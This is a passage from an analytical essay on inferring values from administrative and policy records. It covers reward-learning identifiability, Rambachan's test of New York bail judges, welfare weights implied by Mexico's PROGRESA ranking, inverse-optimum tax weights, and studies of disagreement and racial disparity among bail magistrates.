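For the office, we might make the normative assumption that harm to a child counts equally whichever group the child belongs to. If the children's needs and the costs are otherwise alike, the lower threshold for group A must then come from a mistake or a rule. If we assume instead that the staff judge risks correctly and have no special rules, we can infer from the same files that they value preventing harm in group A exactly twice as much. The files contain useful information, but we can learn about values from it only by adding an assumption from elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the similar point that a reward learned from people's preferences can produce useful behaviour, but without such an interpretation it is no basis for judging anyone's welfare.

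The number of assumptions needed is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic possibility that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for an AI system to start making sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about their motives. On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are so entangled that the system goes wrong as soon as it goes beyond the examples. Without some initial assumptions, the written material doesn't help, because writing is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. A memo stating that the office treats all families alike could be a sincere account of policy or an attempt to avoid criticism.

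In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences should affect both, but many biases affect them differently. An agency could try this by asking staff to review past decisions without knowing who made them. If staff consistently disapproved of the lower threshold for group A, that would make it more likely that the threshold was a mistake or a routine. Martin accepted that someone would still have to say what counts as a bias, though perhaps less often.

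An imperfect model of the staff might be good enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard models of human choice are robust to some kinds of error but very sensitive to others. Even a small mistake about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very different reward function. Under the standard models, several reward functions can also fit the same decisions. This ambiguity does no harm if the learned function is used where it was learned, but the function is not guaranteed to work in a new environment. An office's records might therefore be a decent guide to its own future decisions but a poor guide for another county, or for the same county after a change in the law.

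Skalse and Abate also cite earlier work showing that misjudging which options people had can be disastrous. This is a particular danger with administrative records. If no investigator was free one evening, the office couldn't have investigated the family's case, but an observer who doesn't know this may conclude that the office thought the case unimportant.

### From one person to an agency

Armstrong and Mindermann write about a single decision maker, but their theorem also applies mathematically to an agency whose files may have come from a hundred people. An agency has a policy in the sense that it responds to each kind of case in a certain way, and the proof doesn't require that policy to come from one mind.

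But it is less clear what an agency's reward function would describe. Suppose half the investigators act when p is at least 0.1 and the other half when it is at least 0.3, and cases go to whoever is free. The office will then investigate about half the families between those two levels. A standard model fitted to the combined files would probably represent the office as one inconsistent official with a threshold near 0.2, even though no investigator uses that threshold.

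Each investigator also has their own aims and biases, and the agency combines their decisions through its rotas, budgets and supervisors, so more unknowns could explain the same files. Studying the staff one at a time would not be enough either, because, according to Armstrong, the result still holds for an observer who knows the policy of every human being.

Having many decision makers helps if cases are assigned to them at random, because we can learn something from the cases one official accepts about similar cases that another turned away.

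### Testing judges for mistaken predictions

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) uses this advantage to test whether officials make systematic mistakes. Its main example is the decision to release or detain a defendant before trial, where the judge has to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released.

The judge should release defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below a threshold and detain those whose risk is above it. As with the labellers who had to decide whether a dog broke the rules, her threshold depends on how bad she considers each possible mistake, here releasing someone who then fails to appear or detaining someone who would have appeared. She may also know things that the records leave out, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

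Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, any pattern of release decisions can be explained without saying the judge made a mistake. If the way the judge weighs detention against a missed court date can depend on everything in the record, we can give each kind of defendant a separate risk threshold, chosen to fit the judge's decisions. This requires only that the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as similar ones who were released. Alternatively, we can suppose that every detained defendant would have failed to appear and that the judge somehow knew. Nobody can check this directly because only released defendants have a chance to miss their court date, a problem known as selective labels.

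To rule out preferences as the explanation for an apparent mistake, Rambachan uses an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some characteristic affects a decision only through beliefs or effects, not through what the decision maker prefers. For example, a history of missed court dates may change how likely a judge thinks another missed date is, but not how bad the judge thinks it would be. A researcher could take such an assumption from earlier studies, base it on legal or social norms about what judges ought to consider, or try several versions and see whether the results change.

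Testing the excuse about hidden knowledge requires an upper limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. We can calculate one if judges get their cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants of a certain low-risk kind, of whom 9 fail to appear. Even if all 10 she detained would have failed to appear, the total would be at most 19 in 100. A stricter judge with the same mix of defendants releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. Then at most 13 of the 40 she detained, or 32.5 per cent, would have failed to appear.

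Now suppose that the stricter judge also releases some high-risk defendants, and 45 per cent of them fail to appear. If her predictions were accurate, her threshold must be at least 0.45, or she would not have released this group. But it can be no more than 0.325, or she would not have detained so many of the low-risk group. If the exclusion restriction requires the two groups to share a threshold, no threshold fits, and she would have served her own aims better by detaining fewer low-risk and more high-risk defendants.

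The general test has the same form. Let x₀ stand for the characteristics that may affect the costs and x₁ for the excluded ones. For each x₀, the judge's decisions can be explained without mistakes only if

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁)

where μ₁ is the observed failure rate among released defendants, μ̄₀ is the highest possible rate among detained ones, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all values of x₁. Apart from assuming that both kinds of error are costly, the test doesn't require us to know the judge's values in advance.

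### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to New York City, where a rota assigns judges to court shifts. The main sample has about 569,000 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 265 judges. The test covers the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom heard at least 5,000. Dividing the sample by every recorded characteristic would leave only about four defendants in each group, so Rambachan used a statistical model to predict each defendant's risk and compared ten levels of predicted risk instead.

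The number of judges who failed the test depended on which characteristics could affect their preferences:

| Characteristics that could affect the judge's preferences | Judges who failed, out of 25 | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 14 | 8 |

The paper's main finding, that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest corrected figure, 5 out of 25. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a plainer account of the same work, states clearly that this refers to the 25 busiest judges. The 20 per cent is a lower bound because a judge can make mistakes that the test doesn't detect.

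Where the data were informative, the judges who failed behaved as if the most and least risky defendants were more alike than they were. Their largest errors all concerned defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most of these errors involved Black defendants.

This is an advance on the theorem's pessimistic conclusion. An earlier study of the same courts, by Kleinberg and colleagues, compared the judges' combined decisions with a predictive model's. Rambachan points out that to interpret the difference as error, they had to assume that all the judges had the same values and the same private information, and that those values did not vary with the defendant. Rambachan's test allows judges to differ in their values and private information.

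### What the test cannot show about values

A judge who fails the test may not have made a mistake, because the exclusion restriction could be wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data don't include. Suppose some defendants have relatives who depend on them, which makes them more likely to miss court but also makes detaining them more harmful. A judge who released them for their families' sake could look as if she had misjudged the risk. The test could therefore classify concern for a defendant's family as an error, when it is the kind of value someone might hope to find in court records.

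The results also depend on what we assume the judges were trying to prevent. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as failures to appear, the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64 per cent. When they treated failures to appear, non-violent crimes and violent crimes as separate outcomes, which judges could weigh differently, the share was again at least 20 per cent.

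Passing the test doesn't show that a judge has good values either. If race can affect a judge's preferences, a judge who detains Black defendants at a lower level of risk out of prejudice can pass, because she predicts accurately and acts on her preferences. Rambachan deliberately allows for this kind of discrimination because the test is meant to detect mistaken predictions, not bad motives.

The test doesn't identify routines. A judge might give risk too little attention because she misunderstands it, because she is tired, or because she habitually sets bail according to the charge. Rambachan describes the judges as acting "as if" their beliefs were wrong and leaves the cause for later research. Similarly, if we applied the exclusion restriction to the child protection office by assuming that group membership doesn't affect V or C, the office would fail the test because of the difference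 in thresholds. We still couldn't tell whether the staff had overestimated the risk or were following the hospital rule. If we allowed group membership to affect V, the office would pass.

In New York, the law helps justify some of these assumptions. At the time, it required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the choice of outcome had public authority. (New York changed its rules substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig warn that the findings may not apply to later decisions.) But the law didn't specify how many people it was worth detaining to prevent one missed court date. If a judge passes the test, it gives a range in which her threshold must lie. That range is evidence of how she weighs unnecessary detention against missed court dates, but not of whether anyone else would endorse that weighting.

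Rambachan needed such a weighting to estimate what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed. Using the algorithm only for the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk did at least as well as the judges at every weighting, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20 per cent. Replacing those judges completely improved the results at most weightings, but made no difference or made them worse when an unnecessary detention was counted as between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a failure to appear. Whether the city should replace them completely therefore depends on how bad an unnecessary detention is compared with a failure to appear, which five years of bail decisions don't determine.

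## What values appear when they are inferred from a real welfare programme?

Mexico's PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that began in 1997, avoids two of the problems with New York's bail decisions. A formula ranked the households, so the ranking doesn't mix the judgements of hundreds of officials. The government also randomly chose which villages would join first, so economists could measure how much the programme helped different kinds of household.

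In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used the ranking and the measured benefits to estimate the welfare weights that PROGRESA gave to different kinds of household. This is probably the most direct attempt so far to infer values from a government's allocation.

### Weight times benefit

A household may be near the front of the queue because it will gain a lot from the money, or because the people who designed the queue wanted to favour households of that kind. Björkegren and colleagues separate the two by writing the social value of paying a household as

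ΔS = w(x) · (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + b₃Δv₃ + a)

The three Δv terms are the effects of the money on the household's consumption, its children's sick days and their missed school days. Each b is the value of one of those effects, and a is the value of giving the household money regardless of its effects. The welfare weight w(x) depends on characteristics x, such as income. The model ranks households by ΔS plus a random error, which covers poor measurement and mistakes in the allocation.

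Suppose there is only one kind of benefit, and a programme's ranking implies a social value of 6 for paying a household in the hills and 4 for paying one in the valley. The programme clearly puts hill households first. Whether it favours them depends on how much each household gains:

| Gain to a hill household | Gain to a valley household | Weight on hill households | Weight on valley households |
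|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If hill and valley households gain the same amount from the programme, it gives hill households 1.5 times the weight of valley households. If hill households gain 1.5 times as much, it weights both groups equally. If they gain three times as much, it gives them only half the weight of valley households, even though it still ranks them first. The list of recipients is the same in all three cases, so nobody could infer the weights from the list alone.

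### From a ranking to a set of weights

Björkegren and colleagues first predicted how much each household would gain from the programme. They ran a regression for each outcome, letting the programme's effect vary with the household's characteristics.

The second step is to find the values of w and b that make the observed ranking most likely. A ranking shows only the order of the households, but how consistently one type of household outranks another indicates how much their values differ. Under the model's assumptions about random error, a hill household worth 6 would outrank a valley household worth 4 about 88 per cent of the time. If hill households came first only slightly more than half the time, the estimated difference would be smaller.

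This step needs an exclusion restriction, as Rambachan's test of judges did. If every characteristic that affects benefits could also affect the weights, the weights alone could explain the whole ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some details of a household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect how much it gains but not how much weight it gets. By comparing households that are alike except in these details, the model estimates how strongly the ranking responds to benefits, then attributes the remaining differences to the weights.

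### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA paid families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars, on condition that they attended clinics and sent their children to school. Within poor communities, a household poverty score determined who was eligible. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues studied 7,767 households with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16.

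The money raised household consumption by about 15 per cent on average and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but it had almost no effect on missed school days. Indigenous households gained more than others, especially in consumption.

The results below are in logarithms, so zero means a characteristic made no difference. The last two columns give the weights implied by a revised score from 2003 and those Mexican residents stated in a survey.

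| Characteristic | Effect on original ranking | Weight implied by original score | Weight implied by 2003 score | Weight stated by residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

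The original score ranked indigenous households well above similar non-indigenous households. Indigenous households also gained more from the programme, and after accounting for this, their welfare weight is about 0.84 times that of non-indigenous households. A policy that valued outcomes in the same way but weighted all households equally would have ranked indigenous households much higher still, with a coefficient of 1.987 instead of 0.606.

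The other weights have the same sign as the ranking. A household with twice the income of another gets about 12 per cent less weight, and each additional member adds about 11 per cent to a household's weight. If the head of the household finished middle school, the household gets less than half the weight of one whose head did not.

The model also estimates how much each outcome counts. Families choose how to spend the money, so what they gain from receiving it already includes the value they place on extra food. A positive b for consumption therefore means that consumption counts for more in the policy than it does for the families, which economists call paternalism. About 55 per cent of the programme's estimated value came from providing the money and 45 per cent from higher consumption. Health and schooling together accounted for less than 1 per cent. This is odd for a programme whose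 stated aims included improving children's health and education, although the schooling share was bound to be small because attendance hardly changed.

### How firm the result is

The finding about indigenous households depends on how much the policy is assumed to value consumption, because consumption is where they gained most. Suppose the money raises log consumption by 0.3 in an indigenous household and by 0.1 in another, and the ranking implies that paying the indigenous household is worth 1.5 times as much. Each household's benefit is a plus b times its gain in log consumption. If a is 1 and b is 6, the benefits are 2.8 and 1.6, a ratio of 1.75, so the indigenous household's relative weight is 1.5 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86. If b is only 1, the benefits are 1.3 and 1.1, and the relative weight is about 1.27. The same ranking then implies a preference for indigenous households instead of a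 slight bias against them.

Björkegren and colleagues found something similar in their own checks. The weight on indigenous households became positive when they fixed the value of consumption at a much lower level than they had estimated, when they measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and when they used only the yes-or-no eligibility decision instead of the full ranking. In most of these checks, the weight was still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest.

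In an earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021) reached a different conclusion. Using a different formula for the weights and a different set of characteristics, they found that the weights moved indigenous households up the ranking by an average of 13.3 percentiles. They also estimated that wealthier households benefited most, whereas in the 2025 version poorer households had larger gains in consumption.

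These details don't affect the claim that high priority need not mean high weight. But the evidence depends too much on the analysts' choices to show that PROGRESA valued indigenous households less than others.

### Do Mexicans share these values?

In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents which kinds of household should get transfers, and found the point at which each was indifferent between two kinds. They describe the answers as similar to the weights implied by the original score. Residents also supported some paternalism and valued children's health more than they expected parents to.

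Residents' weights resemble the score's mostly in direction. Like the score, residents gave more weight to households that were poorer, larger or less educated. But the estimates of their preferences on income and household size are too imprecise to rule out no preference at all, and the score's weight on education was about eleven times as large as theirs. Residents also gave slightly more weight to indigenous households, while the original score gave them less. The survey took place 26 years after the programme began, so it can't show what Mexicans thought in 1997.

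Björkegren and colleagues also estimated the outcomes if the residents' preferences had determined the ranking. Average consumption would have been about 1.4 per cent higher, with slightly fewer sick days and missed school days. These averages are close to the programme's own, but the residents' ranking would have given indigenous households far higher priority. Policies with similar average outcomes can help different people, so similar averages are weak evidence of similar values.

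When the government expanded the programme in 2003, it changed the score to give older and smaller households higher priority. Most of the implied weights moved closer to the residents' answers, and the weight on indigenous households became slightly positive. The way the original score was built suggests a more mundane explanation for these shifts than a change in the government's values or greater responsiveness to the public.

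### Weights that nobody chose

*Targeting the Poor in Mexico* (Skoufias, Davis and de la Vega, 2001) describes how households were classed as poor. Staff surveyed every household in the selected communities and added up each one's income, excluding children's earnings. They first classed a household as poor if its income per person was below 320 pesos a month, a threshold based on the cost of a standard basket of food. They then used discriminant analysis, a statistical technique for finding the combination of characteristics that best separates two groups, to produce a formula for each region. This formula, rather than reported income, determined whether a household counted as poor.

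Officials chose to help the poor, and they chose the threshold. It is much less clear that anyone chose the other weights. Suppose two households reported the same income per person, but one was headed by someone who left school early. If households like that one were more often below 320 pesos in the survey, the formula would give it priority over the other. Using their method, Björkegren and colleagues would then infer a preference for less educated people, although the officials may only have wanted to identify the poor.

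A technical assumption may also account for much of the weight on household size, which looks like a preference for large families. Dividing income by the number of people implies that eight people need four times as much money as two, although they can share a roof and a stove. When Skoufias and colleagues simulated typical allowances for shared costs, many large families no longer qualified. They did not settle how large the allowance should be.

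Officials came to see part of the pattern as a mistake. Discriminant analysis tended to select households with more children and to miss older people living without children. By 2001 the programme had started adding households it had missed, because staff felt the original method was biased against the elderly poor. The 2003 score also favoured older and smaller households, which looks more like a further correction of this bias than a change of values.

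The way the formula was built also casts doubt on the exclusion restriction. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the finer details of a household's make-up affect its benefits but not its weight. But Skoufias and colleagues report that dependency ratios, which compare children and old people with working-age adults, played a dominant role in the selection. If the formula gave some households priority because their make-up predicted low income, the model's estimates could wrongly show a high value on consumption, which would lower the estimated weight on indigenous households. Björkegren and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, where an excluded characteristic is a sign of need, but nearly all their results were qualitatively unchanged when they tried other sets of characteristics.

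The designers also could not have relied on the trial's estimates of who would benefit most, because they built the formula first. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the economists' own summary for general readers, nevertheless says that the programme put indigenous households first because they gained more. This may describe the ranking fairly, but it isn't evidence of why anyone chose it. The model treats mistakes as random, so if designers consistently misjudged who would benefit, their error would appear as a welfare weight. For the same reason, nobody could separate an office's values from its mistakes using its decisions alone.

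Officials presented the list of eligible households to a meeting in each community, where villagers could say whether a neighbour was really poor. Of almost 341,000 listed households, only 423 were left out because of a dispute. Officials did not ask the villagers how much weight an extra child or a year of school should have.

Björkegren and colleagues offer the method as an audit that shows which values are consistent with a policy, so that people can decide whether they accept those values. They do not claim to have discovered what officials had in mind. VoxDev suggests that a charity could audit a plan for distributing vaccines and present the results at a public hearing. This seems the best use of the method, because weights approved at such a hearing would have the public support that PROGRESA's lacked.

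Besides an agency's files, an audit of this kind needs an estimate of how much each person would benefit, which is easiest to get from a randomised trial, and a decision about what may count as a value. In the model, any unmeasured outcome counts as worthless or unaffected by the programme. If a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the bias may appear as a preference about income.

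### Inferring values from taxes

Voters and politicians argue about income tax far more than about the formula for a poverty score, so tax rates might be a better guide to a society's values. Economists can infer welfare weights from tax rates using the inverse optimum method, which finds the weights that would make the actual rates the best possible. This reverses the usual theory of taxation, in which economists start with a set of weights and calculate the best rates, allowing for the fact that people may earn or report less income when taxes are higher.

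For the highest earners, the calculation can be reduced to

t / (1 − t) = (1 − g) / (a · e)

where t is the top tax rate and g is the value of an extra dollar to a top earner, relative to a dollar shared equally among everyone. The elasticity e measures how strongly taxable income responds to tax, and a, which is unrelated to the a in the PROGRESA model, describes how quickly the number of people falls as incomes rise. With a top rate of 42.5 per cent and a at 1.5, a standard figure for the United States, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a g of about 0.72. If the elasticity is 0.9, g is zero. The same tax rate could therefore come from a government that cares quite a lot about giving the rich another dollar, or from one that doesn't care at all but thinks higher taxes would raise no more money.

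In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) applied the method to American tax returns from 2012 and found weights that fell from about 1.15 for the poorest to 0.65 for the richest. Hendren mainly uses the weights to measure what redistribution costs. By making the tax system less progressive, the government could give the rich about $1.77 for each dollar the poor lost. Someone can accept that exchange rate as a fact about the economy without thinking it reflects what Americans value.

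Some results are hard to accept as values. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, found that French policy implies a negative weight on the richest taxpayers under some plausible assumptions about how people respond to tax. Taken literally, a negative weight means the government saw a loss to the rich as good in itself. In Sweden, Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, found high weights for people without work, small ones for low earners and a hump around the median income. The hump could reflect competition for middle-income voters as easily as a moral principle.

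Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, turn this difficulty into a general objection. They applied the method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and found that, from 1987 onwards, taxes on high earners were much lower than the usual theory recommends. At least one of three common beliefs must be wrong, though the tax rates don't show which: that tax policy broadly reflects what the public wants, that people have a roughly conventional view of how taxes affect earnings, and that society puts little weight on another dollar for the rich.

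The weights also depended on the year. Before the Tax Reform Act of 1986, either the weights on high earners or the perceived costs of taxing them seem to have been much lower. Using the earlier weights tripled Lockwood and Weinzierl's estimate of the cost of unequal growth. Americans' values may have changed in the 1980s, or the reform may have corrected a tax code that had never reflected those values well.

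In opinion surveys, most Americans say that high earners should pay more, and only a minority believe that officials respond to the average citizen. This suggests that policy doesn't reflect the public's values, but Lockwood and Weinzierl leave the question open because they found that answers may change with the information people receive. If even the income tax fails to reflect the public's preferences, they see little hope of inferring a society's values from its policies.

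A later experiment supports the view that policy and public opinion differ. Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, asked people in a sample of about 4,000 Americans to divide real money between recipients with different incomes. On average, participants valued $1 for one person as much as $1.50 for someone earning twice as much. These weights were 3 to 6 times as progressive as those implied by the tax schedule, but only 1.1 to 2.2 times as progressive as those implied by transfer policies. Republicans and people with above-average incomes were less inclined to redistribute.

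Capozza and Srinivasan estimate that 44 to 58 per cent of the gap between the public's weights and the tax schedule's could be explained by politicians giving more influence to the views of people with high incomes. If politicians do this, the values an AI system took from the tax schedule would reflect both what Americans want and the extra influence of people with high incomes.

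## Do officials who decide similar cases agree?

PROGRESA's poverty score and the American tax schedule are formulas, so it makes little difference which official applies them. But most administrative records come from many officials, each using some judgement. If these officials share a value, similar cases should end the same way no matter who handles them.

The most direct check is to give several officials the same file. In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge asked 50 district court judges what sentences they would impose in identical hypothetical cases. According to *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017), the answers varied widely, and little of the variation came from judges who were always harsh or always lenient. Real records rarely allow this comparison, because usually only one official decides each case. Researchers have to look for similar cases, or for an assignment system that gives officials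 similar cases by chance.

Agreement alone would not show that officials share a value. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how bail for misdemeanours used to be set in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county's judges had adopted a price list that began at $500 and rose in steps of $500 with the charge and the defendant's criminal history. Hearings lasted a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed the list. Two magistrates would have agreed about almost everyone, but only because they were using the same list. Many people stayed in jail because they couldn't pay, and a federal lawsuit led the county to agree to reforms in 2019.

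### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Manchanda and colleagues studied decisions from 2020 to early 2025, when magistrates had real discretion. By then most people arrested for misdemeanours went home without a hearing. Magistrates heard the more serious cases, such as domestic violence, repeat drink-driving and new charges against people already on release. They could set a secured bond, which requires payment in advance, or grant a personal bond, which does not. To set a secured bond, a magistrate had to find clear and convincing evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public.

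The dataset has 22,361 cases decided by 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond 82.5 per cent of the time. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees that reproduced the rulings. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, for example about the defendant's age and earlier warrants, with a predicted ruling at the end of each path. Different trees can fit the same rulings about equally well, so the researchers collected every tree that scored within 1 per cent of the best.

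Some rulings contradicted every good tree for the magistrate who made them. These "unexplainable" cases made up 2 to 33 per cent of each magistrate's total, and about 18 per cent overall. The researchers removed them and fitted a new tree for each magistrate, at most five questions deep, to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the remaining rulings.

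This is weaker evidence of rule-following than it seems, because the researchers had already removed the cases that didn't fit. For the magistrate they call Judge 4, the best original tree was right 66 per cent of the time, while the new one, which was allowed to be more complex, was right 92 per cent. Its accuracy was the same when grants and refusals were weighted equally, so it wasn't succeeding just by predicting refusals.

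The magistrates' rules also differed. Age was important for all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was African American ranked among the top 15 characteristics for 12 of them. Judge 16's trees were wrong about 6 per cent of the time on that magistrate's own cases, but much more often on those of Judges 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers 94 per cent of the time. This disagreement is predicted, not observed, because no defendant in the study was judged by both.

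Manchanda and colleagues compared actual rulings by matching a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. The same magistrate ruled the same way about 76 per cent of the time, while a colleague did so only about 55 per cent of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

A coin toss isn't quite the right comparison, however. If two magistrates each granted personal bonds to a random 17.5 per cent of defendants, they would agree in

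0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.71

or 71 per cent of cases, simply because both usually refuse. The study gave every pair of magistrates equal weight, so a few with small caseloads and high grant rates may have pulled the average below this. The gap between 76 and 55 is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

### Cases that match only on paper

The researchers could match cases only on what the county had recorded, and cases that look alike in the data may be very different. In one pair of family assaults of the same legal class, one man slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first man got a personal bond.

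Such hidden differences could explain the gap between magistrates' agreement with themselves and their agreement with colleagues only if they were more common in some magistrates' cases than in others'. Otherwise, they would reduce both kinds of agreement about equally. The mix of cases did vary between magistrates. A program predicting which magistrate had handled a case was right 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent by chance. Immigration holds, poverty and certain offences were more common in some magistrates' cases than in others', and most of the strongest rules for predicting disagreement used these characteristics. Differences between defendants may therefore explain some of the gap.

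The sample also leaves out many cases in which officials agreed. The researchers excluded more than 34,000 cases in which pretrial staff had found the defendant eligible for release and the magistrate had approved the release on paper. They measured disagreement only in the remaining cases, which were probably harder to decide.

They then read the files of 100 unexplainable cases and found a reason in every one. Some forms contained errors, such as ticks against two incompatible types of bond. In other cases the magistrate knew about events outside the county, or had heard something at the hearing that was not in the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

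Manchanda and colleagues call this noise, because it prevents a model from learning a magistrate's usual rule. But what came out at the hearing may be the record's best evidence of values. A magistrate who treats a beating as worse than a slammed door is making a moral judgement, and only the written reasons record it. Those reasons are imperfect evidence, since people can usually find something to justify a decision. The finding would be more convincing if the files of cases the trees did explain contained fewer such details.

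### When a rota chooses the judge

Assigning cases at random makes it much less likely that officials see different kinds of people. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses random assignment to study 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges. The cases come from the same five years that Rambachan examined for mistaken predictions.

In each county courthouse, a supervising judge schedules judges for day and night shifts. Defendants usually appear soon after arrest, and a coordinator spreads them across the open courtrooms, so police and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. Among defendants who appear in the same courtroom on Wednesday nights in a given month, the assignment of judges is more or less random. Arnold and colleagues checked this by testing whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their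 judge was, and found little sign that they did. If one judge releases many more people than another from the same pool, the difference must come mainly from the judges.

Judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. Within the same courtrooms and periods, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. That gap alone doesn't show unequal treatment, because the groups may differ in their risk of misconduct, defined here as missing court or being arrested again. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They call any remaining gap disparate impact, after the legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent.

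The following invented figures, for 100 defendants in each group, show how the calculation works:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave well if released | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, the judge releases | 48 (80%) | 63 (90%) |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 40 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge releases | 20 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| Total released | 68 | 81 |

The total gap is 13 points. It is 10 points among defendants who would behave the same way, so disparate impact accounts for 10 points and the difference in risk accounts for the other 3.

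In real data, nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. A judge who released everyone would reveal each group's average risk, because the rota would have given her a representative sample of defendants. No judge does this, but some come fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against the share she released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that 34.6 per cent of white defendants and 43.6 per cent of Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

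With these estimates, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62 per cent of the gap. Two other ways of extending the trend give a share of 79 per cent. If the estimated risk for white defendants stayed the same, the risk for Black defendants would have to be 51.6 per cent for disparate impact to disappear. The difference in risk would then be nearly twice as large as estimated.

### A pattern that most judges share

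About 87 per cent of the judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. This pattern was weaker among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and those who saw a larger share of Black defendants. A designer who treated any widely shared pattern as a value would teach a model to favour white defendants, even though no legislature authorised this and it may break anti-discrimination law.

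Arnold and colleagues also asked what caused the racial disparity. They call a judge racially biased if she releases white defendants at levels of risk for which she would detain Black defendants. A judge who statistically discriminates applies the same risk threshold to both groups and predicts accurately on average, but she relies partly on group averages because she can't judge each person's risk precisely. A Black defendant who would have behaved well may then stay in jail because the average risk for his group is higher.

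To separate the two, they estimated the risk of the defendants whom judges were only just willing to release. If judges used the same threshold for white and Black defendants, this risk should be the same for both groups. It was 65.1 per cent for white defendants and 57.6 per cent for Black defendants, which suggests that judges took bigger risks with white defendants. The difference is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence for racial bias is not overwhelming.

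They also found statistical discrimination. The higher average risk among Black defendants increased the disparity. But judges also had less precise information about individual Black defendants, which reduced the disparity because judges relied more on the group average, and that average was low enough for release.

The model assumes that judges predict risk accurately, although Rambachan's test suggests that some didn't. Arnold and colleagues count mistaken beliefs about Black defendants as racial bias too, because the data can't distinguish such mistakes from a lower regard for Black defendants' liberty. Random assignment therefore can't show how much of the disparity reflects judges' values, though it does show that most of it comes from their decisions.

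### Refugees, disability claims and children at risk

Officials outside the criminal courts disagree too. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, compared American disability examiners who allowed different shares of applications. They estimated that for 23 per cent of applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner they got. The other 77 per cent would presumably have had the same answer from almost any examiner. Some researchers would train models only on decisions where experts agree.

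Among the marginal applicants, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2012), reports that the effect ranged from zero for people with more severe impairments to 50 points for people with less severe ones. If the programme is meant for people who can't work, examiners who disagreed about the more severely impaired applicants were probably refusing some people it was meant to help.

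Rehaag found in *Troubling Patterns in Canadian Refugee Adjudication* that in 2006 some adjudicators accepted virtually every refugee claim they heard, while others accepted hardly any. Some specialised in particular kinds of case, which could explain part of the difference. But in later testimony to the Canadian parliament, published on openparliament.ca, Rehaag said that massive differences remained after accounting for country of origin and other factors. In 2017, one decision maker granted 19 per cent of claims and another granted 97 per cent.

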